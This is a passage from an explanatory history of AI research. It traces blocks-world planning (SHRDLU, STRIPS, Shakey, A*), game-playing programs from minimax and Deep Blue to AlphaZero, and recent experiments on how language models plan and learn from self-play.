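| GPT-5.1 | 32 | $15.69 | 1 h 14 min |
| GPT-5 nano | 13 | $0.16 | 24 min |
| Common Lisp translation | 13 | about zero | about zero |

Hesse ran the test once and calls the scoring a bit ad hoc, because the systems made different moves and their tables no longer matched. The replay's score of 40 measures only a recording. The translation's score of 13 probably understates how well the original performed, since Hesse suspects that the students started from a poor version of the source. GPT-5 Pro's score of 38 is more informative, because the model had to choose actions on a live table. But it took roughly eight minutes per request, while Winograd's program took seconds on a computer of around 1970.

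The GPT models owed little to SHRDLU. They learned from an enormous range of text, most of it about everyday life, and could then talk about blocks as one subject among many. They had no handwritten grammar, dictionary of senses, or demons for piggy banks. Dreyfus had doubted that anyone could start from the blocks and work outwards, and the history supports him on that point. The test doesn't show how well the models handle what Winograd left out, though, because Hesse also gave them a complete and accurate description of the table.

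Some of Winograd's questions have stayed relevant longer than his program. Schlangen observes that language researchers have moved back towards conversations tied to a situation, which SHRDLU had handled early on. He imagines a person sending a household robot to fetch a box cutter from "the drawer in the other room". The robot shouts back to ask which drawer. Later, when the person is looking at a screw, the robot says only "no, the other one", and the person has to work out what it means. SHRDLU had to solve small versions of both problems. Schlangen proposes testing programs with constructed games in which players use language to reach a goal, and SHRDLU's table would fit his definition. He quotes Haugeland to warn designers of such games against simplifying away the real challenge.

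Winograd has extended his own caution to large language models. His seminar notice, *HCI Seminar 2/20, Terry Winograd, Stanford, What's up with AI?*, says that they have "no real understanding or intention", though they often promote the illusion that they do. In his 1974 lectures he had suggested a more practical standard, that someone who carries out your request has understood it. GPT-5 Pro meets that standard for nearly all of his dialogue. But the dialogue has been on the web for many years and was very probably in the models' training data. Memorized answers alone wouldn't have let them move the blocks, but a better test would use a new table and questions from someone who had never read Winograd's.

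## Planning: stacking blocks and the robot Shakey

SHRDLU often had to clear one block out of the way before it could move another. In AI, planning means working out a sequence of actions like this before carrying it out. A planner is a program that takes a description of the starting state, a goal, and the available actions. Each action turns one state into another, so the planner can search by trying actions from the starting state, then from the states they lead to, until it reaches a state that satisfies the goal.

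The number of states grows quickly with the number of blocks. Three labelled blocks can be arranged on a table in 13 ways, ignoring where each stack stands, and ten blocks in almost 59 million. Planning researchers usually kept everything else simple. The planner knew the whole starting state, its actions always worked, and nothing moved unless the planner moved it.

### STRIPS and the three blocks

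In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS, a planner they had designed for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. STRIPS described each action with three lists. Moving a block *x* from *y* onto another block *z* looks like this:

| List | Contents |
|---|---|
| Preconditions (must be true beforehand) | *x* is on *y*; nothing is on *x*; nothing is on *z* |
| Facts deleted | *x* is on *y*; nothing is on *z* |
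| Facts added | *x* is on *z*; nothing is on *y* |

The table always has room, so a planner doesn't need to check or record whether it is clear.

The lists omit anything that stays the same. A program that reasons in pure logic needs a way to establish that moving one block leaves the others where they were, and that nothing has changed colour. Researchers call this the frame problem. STRIPS avoided it by assuming that every fact stays true unless an action deletes it, which is safe when nobody else can touch the blocks.

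STRIPS chose an action by comparing the current state with the goal and looking for an action that would add a missing fact. If that action's preconditions weren't yet true, they became new goals. This works well when the planner can achieve the goals one at a time, but Gerald Sussman, a doctoral student at MIT, found a tiny problem where it can't.

In Sussman's anomaly, blocks A and B are on the table and C is on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If the planner starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and A onto B, but then it can't put B on C without taking A off again. Removing A, putting B on C and putting A back on B brings the total to five moves. If the planner starts with "B on C", it achieves that in one move, but A is then at the bottom of a stack of three. It has to take the stack apart to free A, and if it continues to handle one goal at a time, it needs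 seven moves in total.

The best plan has three moves:

1. Move C from A to the table.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

No plan can be shorter, because every block has to move at least once. The first move prepares for "A on B", the second achieves "B on C", and the third completes "A on B". A planner that completes one goal before starting on the other can't find this plan, whichever goal it starts with. Most later planners can switch between goals, which they needed to do because goals also interfere with each other in many problems without blocks.

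### A robot in specially prepared rooms

SRI's robot, Shakey, was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera and a range finder on top. *Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) dates the project from 1966 to 1972. Shakey had no arm and pushed objects by driving into them. Because the robot was real, its builders couldn't use simulation to avoid the difficulties of seeing and moving, so they simplified the rooms.

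Peter Hart, one of the project's leaders, describes these rooms in Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), *Shakey*. There were about half a dozen, and they contained large geometric blocks. The team painted the blocks so that the camera could see their edges and the range finder could still get a reflection. Shakey tracked its position by counting the turns of its motors, and dark baseboards along the walls helped it correct the errors that built up. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) adds that the rooms were carefully lit, the walls were a single colour, and there were so few blocks that they rarely hid one another. Somebody might secretly move a block during an experiment, but usually only once in many hours.

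Plans went wrong even in these rooms, so much of Shakey's software dealt with failures, which a planner that only prints its plan doesn't have to do. To go through a door, Shakey used a short list of conditions, each paired with an action. If it was in front of an open door, it went through. If it was near an open door, it lined itself up. If it was near the door but had no information on whether the door was open, it took a picture. If the door was closed, it reported failure, and otherwise it drove towards the door. Shakey carried out the first action whose condition was true and then started again at the top of the list, so it could correct a small error on the next pass. A program called PLANEX monitored the whole plan. It could replan after a failure, reusing parts of the old plan, or skip steps if Shakey was closer to its goal than expected.

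Because the robot was physical, the team also had to work on computer vision. They had planned to use existing methods but found very few. In 1972 Hart and Richard Duda therefore reworked a patented method for finding straight lines in images, now known as the Hough transform. The original version broke down on vertical lines, whose slope is infinite. Hart and Duda instead described each line by an angle and a distance, which both stay finite. Some cars now use the method to warn drivers who are drifting out of their lane. Unlike Waltz's filter for line drawings, it can tolerate gaps in a line, because each point contributes evidence separately.

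### A* and the shortest route

Shakey also needed to find its way around obstacles. Hart, Nilsson and Bertram Raphael developed a search method for this and published it in 1968 as A* (pronounced "A star"). For each place *n* that the search has reached, A* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to *n*, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. The search always continues from the place with the lowest f.

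Suppose a driver wants to get from a station to a harbour. Roads lead from the station to a mill, a bridge and a quarry. A winding 9 km road runs from the mill to the harbour, and a straight 5 km road runs there from the bridge. The quarry is in the wrong direction. The program uses the straight-line distance to the harbour as h.

| Place | g: km driven | h: km to go, in a straight line | f |
|---|---|---|---|
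| Mill | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Bridge | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Quarry | 2 | 11 | 13 |

A* continues from the mill first and finds a route to the harbour of 3 + 9 = 12 km. It keeps searching because the bridge has an f of 10 and might lead to a shorter route. From the bridge it finds a route of 5 + 5 = 10 km. No other place has an f below 10, so this must be the shortest route. The program never searches the roads out of the quarry, since even a straight one to the harbour would bring the total to 13 km. A search that used g alone would have started with the quarry.

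The guarantee depends on h never being too high. If the program had estimated the remaining distance from the bridge as 8 km, the bridge's f would have been 13, and A* would have returned the longer 12 km route. Straight-line distance is never too high because no road can be shorter. A* can also search the states of a planning problem instead of places on a map. In Sussman's anomaly, g could be the number of moves made so far and h the number of blocks that still have to move.

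Leading journals rejected the paper on A*. Hart guesses that the editors sent it to mathematicians, who were unimpressed by theorems limited to finite networks and saw no important difference between a network of ten places and one of ten trillion. According to SRI's *75 Years of Innovation*, driving directions on phones and satellite navigation devices now use A*. Robohub's *Shakey is first robot to receive IEEE Milestone award* (2017) also lists video game characters and the Mars rovers as uses, though some of these programs use later variants. Both accounts are celebratory, but Robohub also reports that 460 US patents referred to A* by 2015.

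The method remained in use because it did not depend on Shakey's rooms. It needs a network, the length of each link, and an estimate of the remaining distance that is never too high. A road map supplies all three, so the simplifying assumptions were already nearly true for route finding.

### From STRIPS to a common language

STRIPS mainly survived as a way of stating problems. In 1998 Drew McDermott and the organizers of the first international planning competition defined the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), with STRIPS-style actions as its basic level. One PDDL file describes the kinds of objects and the actions, and another gives the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Researchers could then run any planner on any problem without translating it by hand. *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* reports that five planners entered the first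 competition and sixteen the second, in 2000.

Planners have also controlled real machines. In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent, which included a planner, operate the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for parts of several days. A spacecraft's activities, such as turning, running its engine and taking pictures, take time and overlap. Basic STRIPS actions had suited stacking blocks, but they have no duration, so Remote Agent's planner used timelines and constraints on those timelines instead. It still planned from an explicit model of what actions do.

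### Brooks and the warehouse

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in the 1980s that this whole line of research had left out the hard part. Woolridge (2021), in *Hitting the Books*, explains his objection by noting that a program that stacks simulated blocks perfectly would be of no value in a warehouse. The difficulty there is perceiving the boxes, and the simulation already supplies what perception would have to provide.

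Shakey gives this argument some support. Brooks notes that Shakey and two similar robots, in Stanford and Toulouse, were extremely slow even in prepared surroundings. They spent much of their computing time perceiving and modeling the world, and relatively little planning. Their designers assumed, at least implicitly, that they could solve the problem for a static world first and then extend the robots to a changing one, but none of the robots was ever extended this way. Twenty years after Shakey, no mobile robot could do in an ordinary office everything Shakey had done in prepared surroundings. In the early 1980s, a US military project to build a self-driving vehicle first tried building a three-dimensional model of the road and planning a path through it. The models were often badly wrong. Two teams got vehicles to follow roads only after they dropped the model and steered directly by where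 the road appeared in the image.

Brooks built robots on the same principle. One of them, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. The part that found a can drove the robot into position but sent no signal to the arm, which started to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can. Brooks's slogan was "the world is its own best model". But in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) conceded that his side relied on hope too. Traditional researchers hoped that the sophisticated reasoning they had shown in impoverished worlds would become robust in complex ones, while he hoped that the simple behaviour he had shown in complex worlds would become sophisticated.

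Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, replied that researchers could study complete agents in real environments without building robots, because an operating system or a database is a real environment in which experiments are cheap. Etzioni's group was building an agent for the Unix operating system, which had already led them to work on planning with incomplete information and on mixing planning with action, two difficulties that blocks worlds leave out. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that a creature can do a surprising amount without concepts, but argued that there is a limit.

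Later robots weakened Brooks's case against Shakey's design, though not his point about simulated blocks. In 2005 the self-driving car Stanley won a race across the Mojave Desert, and its project leader, Sebastian Thrun, wrote that the core of its software had layers just like Shakey's. By November 2014 three robots at Carnegie Mellon University had together driven 1,000 km around its buildings without a human driver. Edward Feigenbaum, who tells this story in Kuipers and colleagues, doubts that Shakey covered one kilometre in total. Sensing, modelling and planning did eventually work outside specially prepared rooms, but only after decades of advances in sensors, perception and computers that work on blocks-world planners could not have provided.

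### When the benchmark has the wrong structure

Brooks objected to what blocks worlds leave out, but another problem can arise even when the simplified task and the real one have exactly the same form. In flow-shop scheduling, every job goes through the same machines in the same order, and the scheduler has to choose the sequence of jobs that finishes all of them as early as possible. Researchers had compared algorithms on a standard set of problems with random processing times. Processing times in real factories are less random. A large job, for example, may be slow on every machine.

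In 1999, Adele Howe, a co-author of *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, and three colleagues generated problems with more realistic structure and found that success on the standard set did not carry over to them. A 2002 follow-up, *Contrasting Structured and Random Permutation Flow-Shop Scheduling Problems*, reported that most algorithms easily found the best possible schedule for the majority of the more realistic problems and differed only slightly on the rest. The random problems were harder, but the differences researchers had been competing over hardly mattered on the more realistic ones.

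The blocks world had a similar weakness. In 2001 John Slaney and Sylvie Thiébaux found that its best-known benchmark problems were unusual even among blocks problems, because they needed only short plans and their best plans were easy to find. At a major conference in 2000, seven of the twelve papers on improving classical planners had used the blocks world.

### Language models as planners

Researchers used blocks as a benchmark again to test whether large language models could plan. PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, included problems with at most five blocks, all solvable in 16 steps or fewer. Language models at the time couldn't reliably solve even simple planning problems, and they failed almost completely when researchers replaced the familiar names with meaningless ones. Many people concluded that the models were matching patterns in text about blocks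 rather than planning.

This conclusion was out of date within three years. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested newer models on 360 fresh problems, 45 from each of eight domains in the 2023 planning competition. The blocks problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, had one attempt and could not use tools, and a program called VAL checked every plan. The researchers then replaced the names of actions, objects and relations with random strings and repeated the test. Renaming does not affect a classical planner, which never uses the meanings of names.

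| System | Solved, normal names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) | Blocks problems only, normal / random (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 / 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 29 / 29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 / 39 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 / 12 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 | 28 / 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 / 3 |
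| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 / 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |

The totals hide large differences between types of problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best where the same pattern of actions repeats, but it solved only 16 of the 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, while LAMA solved 34. It also needed far more computing power than the classical planners, which ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

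Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognized a familiar problem behind the random names in four domains, including blocks, but never in the other four. Renaming reduced the number of problems it solved by a net total of seven in each group. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been much larger in the domains it failed to recognize.

On blocks problems, the model often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This strategy solves Sussman's anomaly in three moves and any other blocks problem in at most two moves per block, but it can waste moves by taking apart stacks that were already right. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, therefore tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest plans. It did so on some problems with more than 100 blocks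 to collect from separate towers, while LAMA began to struggle at about 25. A version of A* solved none, but it had only 60 seconds for each problem. When the researchers disguised the blocks as an abstract graph, the model still found shortest plans, although it began to fail at about 90 goal blocks.

These problems had at most one goal block in each tower, so the model could deal with the towers separately. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, the model solved about as many problems as before, but the share it solved with the shortest plan fell from 21 to 10 per cent. Interfering goals, as in Sussman's three-block problem, still made efficient planning harder.

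The results matter for planning in the world because any agent that acts over a long period has to track what its earlier actions have changed. Language models can now do this over hundreds of steps, even without helpful names. But Brooks's objection applies to Gemini as much as it did to STRIPS, since the PDDL files gave the model a complete and correct account of the world. A warehouse robot would have to produce that account from its cameras and revise it whenever somebody moved a box. Corrêa and colleagues suggest combining a language model, which can handle incomplete descriptions in ordinary language, with a classical planner, which offers formal guarantees. Those guarantees would still cover only what is in the file, so if the description left out a box in the aisle, VAL would accept a plan that drove the robot into it.

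## Chess, checkers, backgammon and Go

The rules of a board game are complete, unlike a planner's description of a warehouse, so a program that follows them simulates the game perfectly. Every game ends with a clear result, and the opponent has the same task as the playing program, so a copy of that program can play the other side. In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, Togelius (2016) adds that a computer can simulate millions of moves a second and that board games seem to require thinking.

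In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He chose the game for similar reasons, and he also thought that a good chess program would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who had to justify the expensive computer time he was spending on chess, called the game the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is small, cheap and quick to reproduce.

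In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Ensmenger (2011) attributes much of chess's appeal to its culture. Players already had a written notation, huge collections of recorded games, tournaments, and numerical ratings. Chess programmers could therefore show measurable progress year after year, which researchers working on language could not.

### Minimax and alpha-beta search

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of moves, replies, and replies to those. It can rarely reach the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions there. A simple score counts 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, then subtracts Black's total from White's, so a positive score favours White. The program then works backwards using a procedure called minimax, which assumes that White always picks the highest score available and Black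 the lowest.

Suppose White can play A or B. Black has two replies to A, which lead to scores of +3 and +5, so A is worth +3. Black's first reply to B leads to +1. The program can ignore Black's other replies to B, because B is worth at most +1 and A guarantees +3. Alpha-beta search skips branches in this way, using two bounds, alpha and beta, to record the score each side can already guarantee. It always gives the same answer as minimax.

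The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at the moves. In the example, starting with B would have saved nothing. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives the formula for the best case, in which the program always tries the best move first. With *w* moves in each position and a depth of *d* moves, counting both players' moves, the number of final positions falls from w^d to

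w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. Chess has about 35 moves per position. At depth six, minimax has to score 35⁶ = 1,838,265,625 positions, and alpha-beta in the best case only 35³ + 35³ − 1 = 85,749. With the same perfect ordering, a program could search to depth twelve for about twice the work that minimax needs for depth six.

Stopping a search at a fixed depth causes strange mistakes. In one of Marsland's examples, a program is about to lose its queen but can delay the loss by giving up four pawns, one after another. The sacrifices push the loss of the queen beyond the depth of the search, so the program counts the queen as saved.

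Researchers had known about alpha-beta pruning since the 1950s, but Marsland reported in 1986 that chess programs were still its main application. This is probably because alpha-beta assumes an opponent who always chooses the move that is worst for you. A driver looking for the shortest route has no such opponent, so the A* search algorithm was useful to far more people.

### Deep Blue and the racing flies

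Shannon distinguished chess programs that look at every move to a limited depth from those that follow only the most promising lines, as a strong human player does. He preferred the second kind. But exhaustive search was easy to program and hard to break, and it improved with every new computer. After an exhaustive program won the main American computer championship in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective approach.

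The exhaustive approach peaked on 11 May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The machine combined a 30-processor IBM supercomputer with 480 chips dedicated to generating and scoring chess positions. It examined 200 million positions a second, while Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's rate at two positions a second.

Deep Blue contributed little that people could use on other problems. Its designers had built chess knowledge into the chips, so they couldn't be used to schedule a factory or interpret a sentence. The supercomputer was useful elsewhere, but it was already a commercial product. IBM dismantled the machine after the match. Simon had written in 1973 that building a successful chess machine would seem to mean penetrating to the core of human intellectual endeavour. Deep Blue settled that question by showing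 that people could build a machine that won at chess without doing so.

John McCarthy, who had helped to found AI, blamed the tournaments. If geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies for racing, wrote McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, they would have some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He listed three things that people do when they play chess and that programs need for harder problems:

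- People consider only a few promising moves. Early programs did this too, but sometimes discarded good moves, so programmers replaced selection with computing power.
- People notice that a move is bad for the same reason as in an earlier position. An early Soviet program could do something similar, but by 1997 programs were rejecting the same moves millions of times each.
- People divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and then consider how the parts interact. On a board 32 squares wide, they would play almost as well as usual, while a program like Deep Blue could no longer search deeply.

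McCarthy wanted tournaments with severe limits on computation, so that programmers would have to work on these abilities. Ensmenger agrees that chess produced little theory, but blames the dominance of minimax more than the game itself. He suggests that AI might have developed very differently if researchers had chosen Go, which has too many moves for exhaustive search.

### Learning from play: Samuel and TD-Gammon

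A smaller group of researchers had been using board games to study learning. In a 1959 paper, Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program he had written that improved by playing against itself. It scored a position by adding up features, such as the difference in pieces, each multiplied by a weight. It then compared this score with the one it got by searching ahead, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer together. The score from the search was usually more accurate because it came from positions nearer the end of the game. Samuel reported that the program needed only eight to ten hours of play to become better than he was.

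The method had a weakness. A program can make all its scores agree by giving every position the same score, which teaches it nothing. Samuel guarded against this by fixing the weight for having more pieces. A better solution is to tie the scores to the results of real games, as temporal-difference learning does. Let V(s) be the program's estimate of its chance of winning from position *s*, and *s′* the position that follows. After each move the program makes the change

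V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

where α is a small number that controls how fast it learns. If a position has an estimate of 0.50, the next has 0.60 and α is 0.1, the first estimate rises to 0.51. At the end of the game, the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) takes the place of V(s′). Over many games, information about who won spreads backwards from the final positions to the opening.

Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, applied this rule to backgammon in the early 1990s. Backgammon has 21 different dice rolls and about 20 ways to play each, or some 400 possibilities per turn, so deep search is impractical and good judgement matters more. His program, TD-Gammon, used a neural network to estimate the chance of winning and learned by playing against copies of itself (self-play). After 1.5 million games, a version that also used some hand-designed features lost to a leading professional by a single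 point over 40 games. Experts changed how they played certain opening rolls after studying its choices.

TD-Gammon's success at backgammon was hard to repeat for years, even though its method had looked general. Attempts at chess and Go produced much weaker players. KnightCap, a chess program of the late 1990s, learned quickly from games against varied opponents on the internet but poorly from self-play.

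Backgammon was unusually well suited to learning by self-play. The dice push a self-taught player into many different positions, while a chess program playing itself can keep repeating a few lines. Dice also make the chance of winning change gradually from one position to a similar one, which suits a neural network, whereas in chess moving one pawn can turn a win into a loss. Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair tested this explanation in the mid-1990s by training a backgammon network without temporal-difference learning. They made small random changes to the network's weights and moved them towards the changed version if it won a few games. This crude method also produced a respectable player, so at least some of TD-Gammon's success came from the game rather than the learning rule.

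### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

In 2006 Rémi Coulom published Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves more often than others. The original version evaluated a position by playing random moves to the end of the game and recording who won. Risi and Preuss (2020) explain in *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* that this gives up the guarantee of finding the best move in order to handle much larger trees. The method greatly improved Go programs, but they still couldn't beat the best professionals.

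AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, added two neural networks. A policy network suggested moves worth considering, and a value network estimated who would win. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by self-play and used the resulting games to train the value network. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and used no human games. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to nil. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

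AlphaZero learns like this:

1. One network looks at a position and gives every legal move a probability, P, and the position a value, the expected result.
2. The search adds one position at a time to a tree. At each step down the tree, it follows the move with the highest total of Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n). Q is the average value found after that move so far, *n* is how often the search has tried it, N is how often it has tried all the moves together, and *c* is a constant.
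3. The program plays one of the moves that the search tried most often, and continues like this to the end of the game.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to how often the search tried each move, and its values come closer to the actual results. The improved network then plays the next games.

Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has tried move A eight times and move B once. A has a probability of 0.6 and an average value of 0.50, so its total is 0.50 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.70. B has a probability of 0.3 and an average value of 0.55, so its total is 0.55 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 1.00. The search tries B next because B has a higher average value and has been tried only once.

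The search usually finds better moves than the network suggests by itself, so the network still has better moves to imitate as it improves. This solved much of the problem that had limited self-play after TD-Gammon. But the search has to work out the results of thousands of moves that nobody will play, which is possible only because the rules of a board game let a program calculate each result quickly and exactly.

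McCarthy was right about selecting moves. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined about 60 million. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. But McCarthy had also written that dividing the board into parts was "absolutely necessary for Go", and nobody programmed AlphaZero to do this, though the network may have learned something similar. Ensmenger had written too early to see what researchers would learn from Go. After AlphaZero, Kasparov wrote that the dominance of machines had not ended the role of chess as a laboratory of cognition.

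### What the game-playing methods did elsewhere

DeepMind's MuZero, first described in 2019, removed one of the simplifying assumptions, that the search had to be given the rules of the game. MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead, though it still needed a real game to practise on and a score. It matched AlphaZero at board games, learned Atari video games, and later helped to compress YouTube videos. For YouTube, it chose how much data to use for each frame and reduced file sizes by about 4 per cent on average at the same quality. The YouTube work was a clear case of transfer to a problem where engineers could compute the score automatically.

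AlphaTensor (2022) used a version of AlphaZero to search for faster ways to multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). DeepMind turned the problem into a single-player game. The board is an array of numbers that represents the calculation, each move subtracts a simple pattern corresponding to one multiplication, and the player tries to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. Anyone can check a solution by adding the patterns back up. For two 4-by-4 matrices, the school method needs 64 multiplications, and the best known general method needed 49. AlphaTensor found a method with 47, though it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that works for ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve used language models to write and revise programs, and a checker to score the results.

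AlphaProof applied the idea to mathematical proof. Its moves were steps in Lean, a programming language for proofs whose checker accepts only valid steps. DeepMind combined a language model with search and training like AlphaZero's, and the system practised on about 80 million problems that another model had translated into Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard. People had translated the Olympiad problems by hand, and some solutions took up to three days.

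General language models overtook it within a year. In 2025 experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, writing in ordinary mathematical English and within the 4.5 hours allowed for each of the two papers. By late 2026 general models had solved famous open problems. They can plan an argument, recall related results, and write a proof in Lean when certainty is needed. A perfect proof checker is therefore still valuable, but there are better ways to use it than a tree search over single steps.

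AlphaZero's kind of search may have been hard to transfer to language partly because language has too many possible moves. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had tried this search while developing its reasoning model R1. There were far more possible continuations than in chess, and the researchers couldn't train a value network good enough to guide the search. They got better results by having the model write complete solutions and rewarding the correct ones. This method still used trial and error with a clear result at the end, but it didn't use tree search.

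DeepMind developed both AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and some of the same people worked on both. But AlphaFold 2, the version that largely solved the problem in 2020, learned from protein structures that laboratories had already measured, and it did not use self-play or tree search. So although people often describe AlphaFold as a product of the work on Go, it is not evidence that AlphaGo's algorithm transfers to biology. The work on games may have contributed in other ways, by giving DeepMind money, confidence, and a taste for problems with a clear score. Protein researchers had such a problem in their regular competition to predict structures that nobody had yet published.

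Risi and Preuss describe moving a whole game-playing system to a completely different domain as "possible but utterly difficult", and expect researchers to recombine the parts instead. AlphaTensor comes closest to an exception, but DeepMind first had to turn the mathematical problem into a game.

### Training language models on small games

Recent experiments test whether playing games can improve a model's reasoning about other subjects. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on three games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (which uses only three cards) and a simple negotiation over resources. One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move, and the only reward was the result of the game. The researchers then tested the model on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two with questions from many subjects.

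Because the same model plays both sides, one side's win is always the other's loss. Some roles are also easier, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. Liu and colleagues therefore subtracted the average result for each role from the reward. If the first player averages +0.4, a win counts as +0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their benchmark scores fell.

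As a control, the researchers trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table shows average scores on the eight benchmarks, in per cent. A "base" model has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
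| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

In another control, the model played against a fixed opponent. Playing against a random opponent didn't help. Against a fixed version of Google's Gemini, the model improved at first, then levelled off once it had learned to exploit that opponent. Self-play avoided this because the opponent improved too.

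Liu and colleagues also used a language model to classify the reasoning in the games and the mathematical solutions. Working through cases one by one appeared in 72 per cent of the games late in training and 71 per cent of the solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78 per cent of the games but 28 per cent of the solutions, which is unsurprising because few mathematics problems involve bets.

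The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, but the two models with further training gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Before self-play, the smaller Qwen model did worse than random play at both tic-tac-toe and poker. Afterwards it won 59.5 per cent of its matches against Gemini across six games, while an ordinary instruction-trained model won 57.6 per cent. Self-play may therefore have mostly taught the base models to use abilities they already had, such as working through a problem methodically, and other training can teach them to do this too.

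Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, pointed out that winning doesn't distinguish reasoning that is useful elsewhere from tricks that work in only one game. A model can win at poker by learning that a king beats a queen. They used the same three games and the smaller Qwen base model, but had GPT-4 rate the reasoning in each game. They gave the full reward for winning if the reasoning was general, and reduced or removed it if the reasoning was tied to the game. They also gave a smaller bonus for reasoning that developed from turn to turn.

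The model's score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, but this means six correct answers instead of three. Its score on a programming test rose by 10 points to 78 per cent. Feng and colleagues also repeated the earlier method with its official code. On AMC-23, a set of 40 problems, the model trained with that method scored 45 per cent, below the untrained model's 50, although Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6. The repeat confirmed a large gain on another mathematics benchmark, Minerva Math. Transfer from games probably exists, but any one small test is an unreliable measure of its size. Using GPT-4 as a judge also gives up an advantage of board games, because the reward no longer comes only from the rules.

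In the largest of these experiments, Li, Zhang and colleagues (*GAMESMITH*, 2026) had language models write 26 new games in the style of the original three. They kept a game only if a second model, given the same description, wrote a program that produced the same results. The language model Qwen3-32B played the games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its written reasoning and moves before continuing with self-play.

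Li and colleagues included a control that the earlier experiments lacked. The same large model also solved ordinary reasoning problems, and the smaller models imitated an equal amount of that material. The scores are percentages averaged over 13 benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Imitating ordinary problems | Imitating the three old games | Imitating the larger set of games | The larger set, then self-play |
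|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

For the smaller Qwen model, imitation accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained, and self-play for 2.4. Ordinary problems raised its score nearly as much as games did. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the moves, its score fell to 28.8, far below where it started. Most of the benefit therefore came from a stronger model's written reasoning, and games were one of several ways to obtain it. For Mistral-Nemo, ordinary problems worked much better than games.

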